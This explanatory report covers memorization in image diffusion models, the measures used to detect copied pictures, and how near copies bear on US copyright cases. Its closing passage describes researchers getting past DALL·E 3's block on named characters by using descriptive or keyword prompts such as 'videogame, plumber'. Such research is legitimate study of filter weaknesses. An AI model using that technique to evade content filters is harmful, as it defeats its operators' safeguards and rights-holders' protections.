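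A picture can measurably affect a model without appearing hundreds of times in the training set. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues added images of random noise to a training set and measured how much better the model handled them than similar images it had never seen. Some of the added images reached the maximum score after appearing only twice.

Captions also affect copying. Among pictures duplicated about equally often, Webster found that those Stable Diffusion copied were more likely to have duplicates that shared a caption. When a picture always appears with the same caption, the model can learn to produce that picture from that caption. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that any label that divides the training set into groups makes memorization stronger within a group, even if the labels are random. In their CIFAR-10 test, 0.51% of the images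 that a model generated without guidance were very close to a training picture. This rose to 1.62% when they steered the model towards a category, and to 2.61% when they steered it towards clusters of similar pictures that they had found in its own output.

The way Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts also seems to have contributed. The model passes each prompt to CLIP in 77 slots and fills the unused ones with repeated "end of text" markers. CLIP's developers trained it to summarize the whole prompt in that marker, so a short prompt gives the image network dozens of near-identical summaries. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* tests this by blanking different slots. When the researchers blanked the prompt's words, the output still resembled the memorized picture, with an average SSCD score of 0.42. When they blanked only the filler, the score fell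 to 0.07.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes almost no exact copies. The same paper attributes this more to the model's different text encoder, which doesn't use the repeated marker, than to the removal of duplicates. The blanking experiment is strong evidence that the filler matters in version 1.4, but the comparison between versions is weaker evidence because the developer changed the data and the encoder together. The Stable Diffusion 3 developers changed only the data and saw a large effect, so duplicates must matter even in a model of the newer design.

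The filler doesn't explain every kind of copy either. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, measured how much weight the image network gives to each part of a prompt. For exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the end marker received unusually high weight, but so did several words, some of which received more than the end marker. For template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end marker received no more weight than in ordinary prompts, and less in the early steps.

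Training for too long can also cause memorization. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 while tracking its error on the training pictures and on 1,024 held-back pictures. At first both errors fell, so the model was learning things that also held for new pictures. Then the errors diverged, and the model began to memorize. By the end, the average similarity between its output and the nearest training picture had doubled.

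Model size also appears to matter, though its effect is hard to separate from the other causes. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted pictures only from the largest version of each model. Imagen's three unduplicated pictures also suggest that size matters, but Imagen had a smaller training set and longer training than Stable Diffusion. Many of the pictures that Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted had backgrounds that were unusual for their subject, and five of them came out of both VAR and RAR. So a picture can be easy to memorize because it is repeated often in the training data or because it is unlike the other pictures there.

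### What the counts were for

Carlini wrote his 2025 essay because lawyers were citing his papers to argue both that models infringe copyright and that they don't. His concern with privacy had shaped the searches as well as the definition. The researchers looked for faces and phone numbers rather than creative work, chose prompts to bring out the worst case, and stopped once they had proved their point.

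His example of the last problem is the 2020 study of GPT-2, which people cite as showing that the model memorized only 600 pieces of text out of billions. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by hand and found that 600 were memorized. They didn't look further because one leak was enough to establish the risk to privacy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise calls extraction an imperfect tool for measuring memorization.

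Carlini writes that the researchers tried fairly hard and found about a hundred reproduced training pictures, so the rate looks lower than for text. He conjectures that this is because a whole picture takes up as much room as tens of thousands of words. He also notes that Stable Diffusion is small by today's standards and that larger models might memorize more.

### 350,000 or 175 million?

One court filing that Carlini quotes uses the study to argue that copying is vanishingly rare. It states that of 175 million generated images, "only 109 were duplicates or near-duplicates of the training data". Carlini objects that 175 million is the wrong number to divide by. The researchers tested 350,000 training pictures, and the 175 million comes from trying each caption 500 times. The choice changes the result by a factor of 500:

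- 109 out of 350,000 is 0.031%, or about one caption in 3,200.
- 109 out of 175 million is 0.00006%, or about one image in 1.6 million.

Carlini is right, and the details of the experiment further weaken the filing's version. The 109 are distinct training pictures, while the 175 million are attempts. A caption made the list only if at least ten of its 500 images nearly matched one another, so the search must have produced over a thousand copied images, and a rate per attempt should count all of them. The experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much the two counts can differ. With their method, 0.131% of the 512,000 images they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 were very close to a training picture, but these were copies of only about thirty different pictures, which is 0.006% of the number of images generated.

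The larger percentage is no better as an estimate of how much of its training data Stable Diffusion has memorized. Testing the 350,000 most duplicated pictures raises the percentage, because a typical picture is much less likely to be memorized. Using one caption per picture, generating images by a quick method, and ignoring partial copies all lower it. Nobody knows the net effect. The count shows only that the model had memorized at least about a hundred pictures. Carlini asks lawyers to conclude only that models sometimes reproduce training data and sometimes don't.

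The number 109 is a mistake. The conference version of the paper reports 94 images found by a distance measure and 13 more found by eye, for a total of 107. The earlier preprint gives the same two counts but adds them up to 109. Lawyers copied the wrong total, a judge repeated it, and Carlini uses it in his essay. The difference of two images doesn't affect anyone's argument, but the error shows which version of the paper people were reading.

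### How the parties and judges used the studies

Some filings rely on the paper's wording rather than its numbers. One quotes its statement that diffusion models "are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set", as if copying were the purpose. Carlini replies that the sentence explains a technical difference from GANs, and that nobody who builds a diffusion model wants it to reproduce its training pictures. A filing by Getty Images, the photo agency, states only that researchers have seen Stable Diffusion memorize and regenerate specific training images. Carlini agrees, but doubts this helps Getty much, since the researchers found no Getty pictures among their copies.

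In the lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the programmers who were suing cited a different paper by Carlini and his co-authors, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which found that larger language models memorize more. They argued that Copilot was therefore increasingly likely to reproduce their code word for word. The judge was not persuaded. The study did not focus on Copilot or involve the plaintiffs' code, and the plaintiffs had conceded that Copilot more often produced a modified version. They had also tried and failed to get an identical copy of their code out of Copilot. The judge added that, according to the study, Copilot rarely emits memorized code in ordinary use. Carlini agrees with the ruling overall, but says that he and his colleagues never measured how Copilot behaves.

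In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' case against the image-generation companies, the defendant DeviantArt relied on the study. It argued that because the 350,000 most duplicated pictures had yielded only 109 near copies, the model could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' works. Judge William Orrick declined to dismiss the claims on that basis. He wrote that the study was only one part of what the artists had alleged about how the products work, and that they strongly disputed what its sample and results implied. He was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, so both sides can still argue over the count when the court considers the evidence.

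## What kinds of copying does the strict test miss?

The counts that the parties dispute in *Andersen* cover only near copies of whole pictures. Models can also reuse part of a training picture or return one with a noticeable change, and the strict test counts neither. Researchers have developed other measures for such copies, which find more copying than the strict test does but also flag some images that aren't copies.

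### Mirrored, cropped and template copies

Pixel distance compares each point in one picture with the same point in the other, so two pictures of the same thing can be far apart if its position changes. For example, a photograph might have a brightness of 0.8 in its left half and 0.2 in its right half. If a model generated the mirror image, every value would be off by 0.6. The distance would then be 0.6, four times the 0.15 threshold, although the image is clearly the same photograph flipped. A slightly different crop also shifts every edge. Webster shows generated images that are clearly copies but that his search rejected because the crop and scale had changed.

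Pixel distance can also miss Webster's template copies, such as those of the Shaw Floors advertisements, which show the same furnished room with carpets of many colours. If the carpet fills 40% of the frame, the model gets its colour wrong by 0.3, and the rest of the room matches exactly, the distance is about 0.19, which is too large to count as a near copy.

To find template copies, Webster retrieved the LAION pictures whose CLIP summaries were closest to the generated image. He then masked the region that varies, such as the carpet, and measured the distance between the images over the rest. Plain white backgrounds and textures match by accident under this method, so he excluded images with them.

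Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't remove templates, because two advertisements that show different carpets in the same room are not duplicates. This probably explains why most of the copies Webster extracted from Stable Diffusion 2 were template copies. The duplicate count k can also make a template look rare, because each advertisement may have few near copies in the training set even if the same room appears there many times.

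Masks can detect copying only if the copied material stays in the same position. Webster often saw patches of training images appear in a different part of the generated image, and his method does not detect these copies.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) looked for copied objects. Under its working definition, an image replicates training content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training picture, ignoring minor differences such as those caused by flipping or recolouring. The researchers chose not to define how similar two objects must be, because that depends on the viewer and on how much pictures of that kind vary. Instead, they published scores and examples and left readers to judge.

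One method uses copy-detection features. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a program multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the products to get a similarity score. SSCD's developers trained such a network to give heavily altered pictures nearly the same lists as the originals. A flipped or recoloured copy can therefore score highly even though its pixel distance from the original is large.

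A single score for the whole picture can miss copying when an image combines several sources. Suppose a model takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, unrelated one. The result can't score as almost identical to both photographs, because the two photographs would then have to score as similar to each other. Somepalli and colleagues addressed this by splitting the list of numbers representing each image into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks and keeping the highest score.

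Researchers tested ten networks on ten collections of pictures, five of which they had built by planting copied material in other images. One network, the copy detector SSCD, scored 99.9 out of 100 when half of an image was a copy, but only 66 or 67 when the researchers had cut out an object or background, altered it and pasted it into an unrelated photograph. So even a good copy detector misses many small copies.

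The researchers chose SSCD, a copy-detection model, to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it was fast. They generated images from 9,000 randomly chosen captions and searched 12 million training pictures for matches. About 170 images, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among them. In one, only the painting on the wall had changed. In another, the model had reused only the background. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt reproduced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

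None of the generated images matched the picture whose caption had produced it. Carlini and colleagues compared each generated image with the caption's own picture, so their check would have missed all of these copies. This is one reason 1.88% is so much higher than their 0.03%, but the two rates also measure different things, since 1.88% is a share of generated images and 0.03% is a share of the training pictures tested.

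The 1.88% figure probably understates how much content is copied, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. It missed a copy of Munch's *The Scream*, for example, because the matching picture was in the unsearched data. The same team later tested prompts written by real users. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* reports that about 1.2% of 100,000 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored above 0.5 when compared with roughly 400 million training pictures.

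Some of those high scores came from images with simple textures, which resemble many pictures without copying any of them. Somepalli and colleagues had found a similar problem with a model trained on ImageNet. Its highest scores came from images of theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, but the top matches they inspected were very similar pictures, with no exact copies. Separate photographs of theatre curtains look alike. Kriplani and colleagues therefore advise using SSCD only on collections that resemble its own training data.

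### Copying part of a picture

A copy-detection score can also depend on parts of the image that the model didn't copy. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show generated images that reproduce the same part of a training picture but fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold because the rest of the image differs. They call copying part of a picture local memorization, as opposed to global memorization of the whole picture.

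Their method finds the copied region from inside the model. As Stable Diffusion removes noise, it weighs each part of the prompt for each patch of the image, and researchers call these weights attention. In the last step, the marker at the end of the prompt normally gets almost no attention. When the model is copying, the marker gets a lot of attention in the copied patches, which the researchers call a "bright ending". They use these weights as a map:

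1. If an image scores at least 0.5 on SSCD against a training picture, it counts as a copy.
2. If it scores lower, a program multiplies the pixel difference at each point by the map's weight there, so differences outside the copied region hardly matter.
3. If the weighted distance is small enough, the image also counts as a copy.

Chen and colleagues checked the results against labels they had assigned by hand. On partial copies, SSCD alone achieved an F1 score of 0.940, where 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms. Their method achieved 0.995, but SSCD combined with an unweighted pixel distance achieved 0.991, so most of the improvement came from adding a second measure rather than from the map.

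Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the map may work less well on version 2.0, where Zhao and colleagues found no extra attention to the end marker in template copies.

*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding which part of a picture a model has copied, since a distinctive object usually matters more than a background colour scheme. A program first separates the foreground from the background in both the generated picture and the training picture. A similarity measure called MS-SSIM then compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching places, at several levels of detail. If the whole pictures are similar enough, the generated picture counts as a verbatim copy. If not, the procedure compares the foregrounds and then the backgrounds. A picture that fails all three comparisons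 counts as not memorized.

They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 500 prompts on Webster's list. Across 20 images, a single prompt could produce copies of as many as 17 different training pictures. They also tested published methods for removing memorization by changing a model's weights. Most of these eliminated over 90% of the verbatim copies, and copied backgrounds became much rarer, but copied foregrounds persisted. A developer who checked only for near copies of whole pictures would conclude that the removal had almost succeeded.

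Because MS-SSIM compares the same positions in two images, the procedure can miss a copied object that the model has moved or mirrored. It can also wrongly flag images with plain backgrounds. The two kettles photographed independently on white, for instance, would probably count at least as a background copy. Since Di and colleagues started from prompts that already produced copies, their results don't show how often partial copying happens in ordinary use. They saw little memorization with the same prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, but that model may have memorized different pictures.

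### Counting the ways a picture can vary

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization by how freely a model can vary an image, without measuring the image's distance to any training picture.

A picture is a list of numbers, so you can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Most points in this space look like static. Realistic pictures occupy a much thinner surface, because only some changes to a realistic picture leave it realistic. In a photograph of a room, you could change the light or move a chair, but you couldn't change each pixel independently. A picture's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways it can vary and still be realistic.

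A model's output also has a dimension. If the model can return only one fixed picture, the dimension there is zero. If it can return the same room with a carpet of any colour, the dimension is small but not zero. The account therefore covers template copies, which can be far from the training picture when compared pixel by pixel, even though the model's output can vary in only a few ways.

Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes of a low dimension. In overfitting-driven memorization, the model allows less variation than real pictures of that kind have:

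dimension in the model < dimension in the real data

In data-driven memorization, the real data have so little variation that even a perfectly trained model would return nearly the same picture each time. This happens with a prompt that names Hokusai's *Great Wave*, or with a picture that appears thousands of times on the web. The strict test with a low k would exclude the heavily duplicated picture, whereas the geometric account includes it. Better training can fix overfitting, but data-driven memorization calls for changes to the data, such as removing duplicates.

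The researchers tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 86 memorized pictures from Webster's list and about 4,250 others. The memorized pictures tended to have lower estimated dimensions, even when the estimate did not use their captions. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a dimension, so only the ranking of the pictures is informative. No existing method could estimate the dimension of the real data at this scale, so the experiment could not separate the two causes.

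This measure can wrongly flag simple images as copies, because a plain object on a plain background has few ways to vary whether or not the model copied it. Ross and colleagues reduced the problem slightly on small models by dividing each estimate by the size of the compressed image file. A low dimension also doesn't identify which training image the model copied, so someone still has to search for it.

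### One model, many counts

The number of pictures a model has "memorized" depends on which of these measures you choose, and the images themselves don't determine the choice. In Webster's results, Stable Diffusion 2 produced 94% fewer copies than Stable Diffusion 1 if you count only copies of the caption's own picture. If you also count copies of other pictures and template copies from the same search, the reduction is 84%, and the count for Stable Diffusion 2 rises from 4 to 25.

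Researchers who use the same measure also use different thresholds. Somepalli and colleagues examined images with SSCD scores above 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) treats a prompt as memorized if at least one of 20 images scores above 0.7. Di and colleagues compared SSCD scores with their own hand labels for 1,500 images. A template copy almost always scored higher than an image that copied nothing, yet the usual threshold of 0.5 classified only 66% of these images correctly. The researchers could tell that the threshold was in the wrong place only because they had labelled the images.

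*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training picture is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This rule is reasonable for a small collection without repeats. But if the training set contains two copies of a picture, both distances are about the same, and even a perfect reproduction isn't counted as memorized.

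Kriplani and colleagues proposed a way to measure memorization without comparing whole pictures. They gave each training picture a border in a random shade of grey, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 of these pictures, and then had the model fill in the borders. If the model gets the shade right more often than chance, it must have learned something about the individual pictures. It came within 0.1 of the right shade for 1,085 pictures, within 0.05 for 557 and within 0.005 for 68.

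Much of this could be luck. If the shades were spread evenly from black to white and the researchers tested all 5,000 pictures, random guesses would give about 950, 490 and 50. Kriplani and colleagues also found that four remedies, which had lowered SSCD scores by 4% to 16% in earlier work, did not meaningfully change the border counts, and concluded that the remedies don't reduce pixel-level memorization. But a count made up mostly of lucky guesses would hardly change either, so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

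*Could It Be Generated?* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) keeps a strict standard, counting only images that look exactly like a training picture and excluding even a small change of viewpoint. Training pushes a diffusion model towards reproducing its pictures exactly, so the researchers can look for evidence of an exact copy in the model's own prediction errors, without another network such as SSCD. They also require that some prompt produce the copy with significant probability, because with the right inputs a diffusion model can produce any picture, memorized or not. These are good reasons to trust a positive result, but they don't show that partial copying is rare.

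People checking images by eye still need a rule for what counts as a copy. In a longer version of their paper, *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Di and colleagues labelled an image as a verbatim copy only if it looked identical to the training picture. The working definition that Somepalli and colleagues used also covers images that copy a single object, such as a sofa.

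## Does a near copy prove copyright infringement?

A copyright claim can fail even if everyone agrees that a generated picture is a near copy of one in the training data. The copyright may have expired, the defendant may have had permission, the matching parts may be ones that copyright doesn't cover, or a defence such as fair use may excuse the copying.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that memorization, as computer scientists usually study it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. An image can infringe without closely matching any training picture, as a new drawing of a well-known cartoon character may. Even a near copy infringes only if the material is protected expression, someone copied it, and no exception applies. The group thinks people have been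 reading experiments designed for privacy research as if they measured copyright infringement, and Carlini says the same about lawyers who cite his papers. They mainly analyze US law and don't claim that their analysis applies elsewhere.

### Who copied from whom

A near copy is better evidence of copying than of the other two conditions. Lee and colleagues list several innocent reasons why two pictures can look alike. Both artists may have worked from the same older picture, or accurately shown the same thing, such as Grand Central Station at midday. The likeness may be a coincidence, or the plaintiff may have copied the defendant. A positive result on the near-copy test helps to rule these out, because it shows that the pictures are closely similar and that the matching picture was in the training data. Lee and colleagues regard a work's presence in the training set as powerful evidence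 of access.

US copyright law makes people liable even for copies they make unknowingly. A court found George Harrison liable because his song "My Sweet Lord" subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine", a 1962 song by the Chiffons. Lee and colleagues think this rule is a decent fit for image generators, whose inner workings are about as hard to inspect as a songwriter's memory.

A near copy doesn't show whether the infringer is the image service or its user. Courts have treated a copy shop that makes photocopies for its customers as a direct infringer, but not one that only lets customers use the machines. An image service resembles both shops because it runs the model but its users write the prompts.

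A near copy also does not establish who owns the picture. Suppose a hundred furniture shops use the same photograph of a sofa, and one of them sues over a near copy. If the manufacturer's photographer took the photograph and never transferred the rights, the shop has no copyright to enforce, however exact the match.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the training pictures that outside researchers lack. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an evidence agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The studios can then compare outputs with the actual training data, which Webster could not do.

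### Old pictures and licensed pictures

Lee and colleagues note that Midjourney easily replicates Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The painting is in the public domain, so copies of it don't infringe copyright, even if they are close enough to a training picture to pass the test.

Carlini and colleagues extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion, and 35% of them had an explicit restrictive notice. Those pictures give an owner the best starting point, because someone has publicly claimed rights in them and withheld general permission. But the notice doesn't prove ownership, since websites sometimes put notices on pictures that belong to someone else or to nobody. A court can also find fair use despite a notice.

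The 61% without their own notice aren't free to use either. US law stopped requiring notices in 1989, and a photograph with even a little originality is under copyright from the moment someone takes it. Without a notice, it's unclear who owns the picture and which uses the owner has allowed.

Several of the extracted pictures, including the Lotz portrait, have a CC BY-SA licence. Whether a near copy of one infringes depends on what the user does with it. The licence permits people to publish the copy with the credit and other details it requires, but it ends automatically for anyone who leaves these out.

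Some developers pay for their training pictures, so the terms of their contracts matter. Permission to train on a photograph isn't necessarily permission to give customers copies of it. Photograph licences often allow only certain uses, and disputes about those limits predate image generators. In one described by the Ninth Circuit (2000), the photographer Joshua Ets-Hokin alleged that the vodka company Skyy had violated a limited licence by using his pictures in a magazine and a newspaper and on the side of a bus.

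### The vodka bottle and thin copyright

Ets-Hokin photographed Skyy's blue bottle in 1993. The company later hired two other photographers to do the same, and he claimed that their pictures copied his. The Ninth Circuit held in 2000 that his photographs were original enough for copyright, but in *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits Inc* (2003) it decided that the later pictures did not infringe.

The judges relied on two related rules. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there is only one way to express the underlying idea, because protecting it would give its owner a monopoly on the idea. Under the doctrine of *scènes à faire*, copyright doesn't protect features that follow naturally from a commonplace idea or are standard in treating it. There are few ways to photograph a blue bottle for an advertisement, so most of what the pictures shared was unprotected.

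Filtration means removing the unprotected elements before comparing two works. What remains determines how far the copyright reaches. After filtration, Ets-Hokin had only a "thin" copyright, which only a virtually identical copy infringes. The court wrote that "the only constant is the bottle itself", as the later pictures differed from his in lighting, angles, shadows, highlights, reflections and background.

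A work with many creative choices left after filtration has thick protection, which also covers non-literal copies. A novel is the usual example, since someone who rewords it but keeps its distinctive characters and plot may still infringe. Haviv and colleagues say standard commercial product and profile photographs have thin protection, citing the Skyy case. The decision supports their claim about product photographs, but the judges were writing only about the "commercial product shot", and a portrait photographer usually makes more creative choices.

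Lee and colleagues apply filtration to the Lotz portrait. The most obvious similarities between the original and the generated picture are her face and hairstyle, but the photographer created neither, so they don't count toward infringement. The photographer did choose the lighting, framing and focal depth, and similarities in those could count.

A near copy can still be useful evidence when copyright protection is thin, because the owner has to show virtual identity, which is close to what the near-copy test tries to measure. Haviv and colleagues say that for works made up mostly of unprotected elements, infringement requires literal reproduction. In 2000 Judge Dorothy Nelson, dissenting in *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits Inc*, thought that Ets-Hokin should lose outright, but she recognised exceptions for a photograph of a copyrighted photograph and for one that duplicates its every element.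 If an image model returned Ets-Hokin's own picture, with the same lighting and shadows, the arguments that won the case for Skyy would not work.

A small pixel distance doesn't guarantee virtual identity. The differences that helped Skyy, such as shadows and reflections, can take up little of the frame, and two independent product photographs on a white background can fall within the threshold, as the imaginary kettles did. Someone therefore has to compare the lighting and angles before treating a match between two product photographs as evidence of infringement.

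A pending case raises the same issue on a larger scale. EVOX Productions, a car photography company, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using about 104,000 of its photographs without permission to train image generators. In October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Copyright doesn't cover a general look or style. Getting one of EVOX's actual photographs out of a model would be a good answer to this argument, even if the photograph had only thin protection, but generating a new picture of a car in similar lighting would not.

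### Mannequins and watermarks

Some memorized material may have no copyright protection. Haviv and colleagues mention research in which models reproduced standard e-commerce pictures of computer screens and a generic mannequin used to display T-shirts. They suggest that these images have arguably become so generic and functional that copyright probably doesn't cover them. Copyright also excludes names, titles and slogans, so a logo that is just a company's name in plain letters is unlikely to qualify, though trademark law may protect it.

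It makes sense that a plain mannequin has little protection, but it's less convincing that a picture can lose protection as more people use it. Haviv and colleagues support this second claim with *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over Google's reuse of parts of the Java programming language. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the code and ruled for Google on fair use, so the decision doesn't establish that wide use ends protection. A mannequin photograph may appear in thousands of shops only because those shops copied it. Haviv and colleagues accept that popularity alone doesn't remove protection, and that a famous character can still have strong protection.

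Haviv and colleagues' other example is the Getty Images watermark, which Getty says Stable Diffusion tends to memorize. They classify it as functional and therefore outside copyright. A watermark in a generated picture is still good evidence that the model trained on pictures with that watermark, so it helps to prove copying, but not that anyone took protected expression.

### The same copy in two different uses

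An unlicensed near copy of a fully protected photograph can still be lawful, depending on its use. The U.S. Copyright Office explains this with the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision (2023). Andy Warhol made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later his foundation licensed the print without her permission. The Court examined only the licensing, not the making of the print, and found that displaying the print in a magazine served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch wrote that showing the print in a nonprofit museum, or in a book about twentieth-century art, might well be fair use.

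Whether an extracted picture infringes copyright can depend on how it is used. Carlini and colleagues printed generated pictures beside the originals to show that the model had memorized them. They chose their examples carefully, but even an unlicensed picture would probably have been fair use there, since the research was about the copying itself. A magazine that used the same generated portrait to illustrate a profile of the sitter would have a much weaker defence, because photographers charge for that use. Two of the four fair use factors would also tend to count against the magazine, since it would have taken the whole picture and would no longer need to buy the original.

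A court can also reach different conclusions about training and output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a court held that copying books to train the Claude language models was fair use. Haviv and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in that case and in a similar one against Meta had not produced enough evidence of infringing outputs. A ruling that training was fair use wouldn't excuse a near copy that a user receives. According to the Copyright Office, how often a model memorizes works and whether users can extract them may be relevant to whether the training was fair, so a near copy could be evidence in disputes over both training and output.

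### Four questions about an output

Haviv and colleagues want researchers who extract copyrighted material to explain what the result means for copyright. They also want them to report any prior knowledge they used, such as access to the training data. For each output, they propose four questions:

1. Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
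3. Does the similarity persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

The first two follow the law closely. A near copy of a whole picture settles the second because the similarity is literal. It also largely settles the first, once someone has filtered out the unprotected elements.

The third question helps estimate how often customers will receive copies and how much the prompt contributed, but it has less to do with whether a particular output infringes. If you publish an infringing picture, it is no defence that a slightly different prompt would have produced an original one.

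The fourth question is a good way to find generic material. A model that had never seen Ets-Hokin's photographs could still draw a blue bottle standing upright against a plain background, so those features are weak evidence of copying. But the question can mislead as a test of liability. Lee and colleagues point out that copyright law doesn't excuse someone for copying a work because they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Two people can independently create the same picture without infringing, but a defendant who did copy can't use the possibility of independent creation as a defense.

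### When a near copy is strong evidence

Haviv and colleagues are right that memorization alone doesn't prove infringement, but hardly any single piece of evidence does. How much a near copy helps prove infringement depends on the picture, and it helps a great deal when the picture is a distinctive photograph.

A model might return the whole frame of a studio portrait for which the photographer chose the pose, background, lighting and lens. If a person compares the two and confirms the match, copying is close to settled, because coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. Substantial similarity is also close to settled, because the photographer's choices still match after filtration removes the sitter's face. Lee and colleagues call this the straightforward case, because "wholesale literal copying yields substantial similarity". Haviv and colleagues don't really disagree, since they describe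 the near copies in the 2023 research as replicating pose, lighting, background and framing, which they call the photographer's protected choices. The defendant would then have to argue about ownership, permission or fair use.

Even then, a jury may have to judge the similarity, and juries are hard to predict. In the Miles Davis tattoo case, the jury found for the tattooist although she had worked from the photograph. But a near copy resembles the original much more closely than a tattoo resembles a photograph, so a copyright owner with a near copy would have a stronger case.

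A near copy of a film still, illustration or painting that is still under copyright can infringe, as a near copy of the studio portrait can. Product photographs get narrower protection, so a near copy can infringe but a merely similar picture usually doesn't. Even a perfect reproduction of *Starry Night*, the Getty watermark or a company name in plain letters doesn't infringe copyright. For a CC BY-SA picture, the test can show that the model copied it, but not whether the person who published the copy gave credit.

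Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion showed people or products. These were probably photographs that involved at least some creative choices, and even thin copyright protection covers a near copy of the whole frame. For the extracted logos, a court would first have to decide whether the design was original enough to protect.

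## Can there be infringement without a near copy?

A developer could lose a copyright case even if the most thorough possible search of its image model found no near copies. Copyright protects fictional characters even in poses and scenes that nobody has drawn before, so a generated picture can infringe without matching any training picture. Copyright also restricts the copying a developer does to assemble the training data, which happens before the model generates anything.

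### A car that copied a character

The leading US decision on copyright in characters is *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, as it appeared in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the replicas infringed DC Comics' copyright, although Towle hadn't reprinted a comic book or copied a frame of film. The court held that the Batmobile is itself a character protected by copyright, and that his cars copied it.

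Under the court's test, copyright protects a character that

1. has physical as well as conceptual qualities,
2. has traits consistent enough for people to recognise it wherever it appears, and
3. is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

A stock figure, such as a magician in ordinary magician's clothes, isn't distinctive enough for copyright protection, so anyone may draw one. But a character doesn't have to look the same every time to be protected. Although the Batmobile's design changed often over the decades, it remained a crime-fighting car with bat-like features and advanced gadgets. Pixel distance can't capture this kind of likeness because it compares two individual pictures, and there is no sensible way to measure it between a comic-book panel and an actual car.

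Haviv and colleagues cite the Batmobile case as an example of thick protection. They add that a character can gain protection as its authors develop it, while they think a mannequin photograph loses protection when every shop uses it.

### Darth Vader in a new pose

Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain with the black helmet, breathing mask and cape, should easily pass the Batmobile test. An image generator asked for Vader ironing a shirt will probably draw a scene that appears in no film still or poster. Suppose his figure fills 40% of the frame and exactly matches a training picture, and the rest of the frame differs by 0.3. The distance is then 0.3 × √0.6, or about 0.23, well above the 0.15 threshold for a near copy. If his pose were new, his figure would differ too, and the distance would be larger.

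Cooper and Grimmelmann give a generated picture of Vader as an example of output that isn't memorization. The picture doesn't reproduce any one training picture, because the model has learned what he looks like from many. Their definition is sensible, but under it a picture can infringe even if the model has memorized nothing.

A famous character appears in thousands of different pictures, and the model learns what those pictures have in common. For Vader, that includes the helmet, the mask and the cape, which are much of what copyright protects. Removing duplicates from the training data is the best-supported remedy for near copies, but it does little about characters, because two different stills of Vader are not duplicates.

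Not every picture of a famous character infringes. The U.S. copyright in the first Mickey Mouse cartoons, from 1928, expired at the start of 2024, so anyone there may now draw Mickey as he looked then, but not with features Disney added in later works still under copyright. A parody may be fair use. The owner also has to show that the picture copies the character itself, not just an idea such as a masked villain in a cape.

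### Asking for a plumber and getting Mario

Users can get a protected character without naming it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* with 50 popular characters, including Batman, Pikachu, Elsa and Nintendo's Mario. Their main experiments used four image generators and a video generator that anyone can download, and they also tried OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, judge whether each image was recognisable as the character, and it was right 82.5% of the time.

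When the prompt was the character's name, the image generator they studied most closely, Playground v2.5, produced about 30 of the 50. The researchers then left the names out:

- **Descriptions.** They had GPT-4 describe each character's appearance in about 60 words. Those prompts produced about 48% of the characters.
- **Keywords.** They picked words that often appear near the character's name in LAION's captions. Five such words worked almost as well as the long description, and twenty worked better.

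The two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. DALL·E 3 blocked requests for Mario and Batman by name, but the researchers got it to generate both characters with descriptive prompts.

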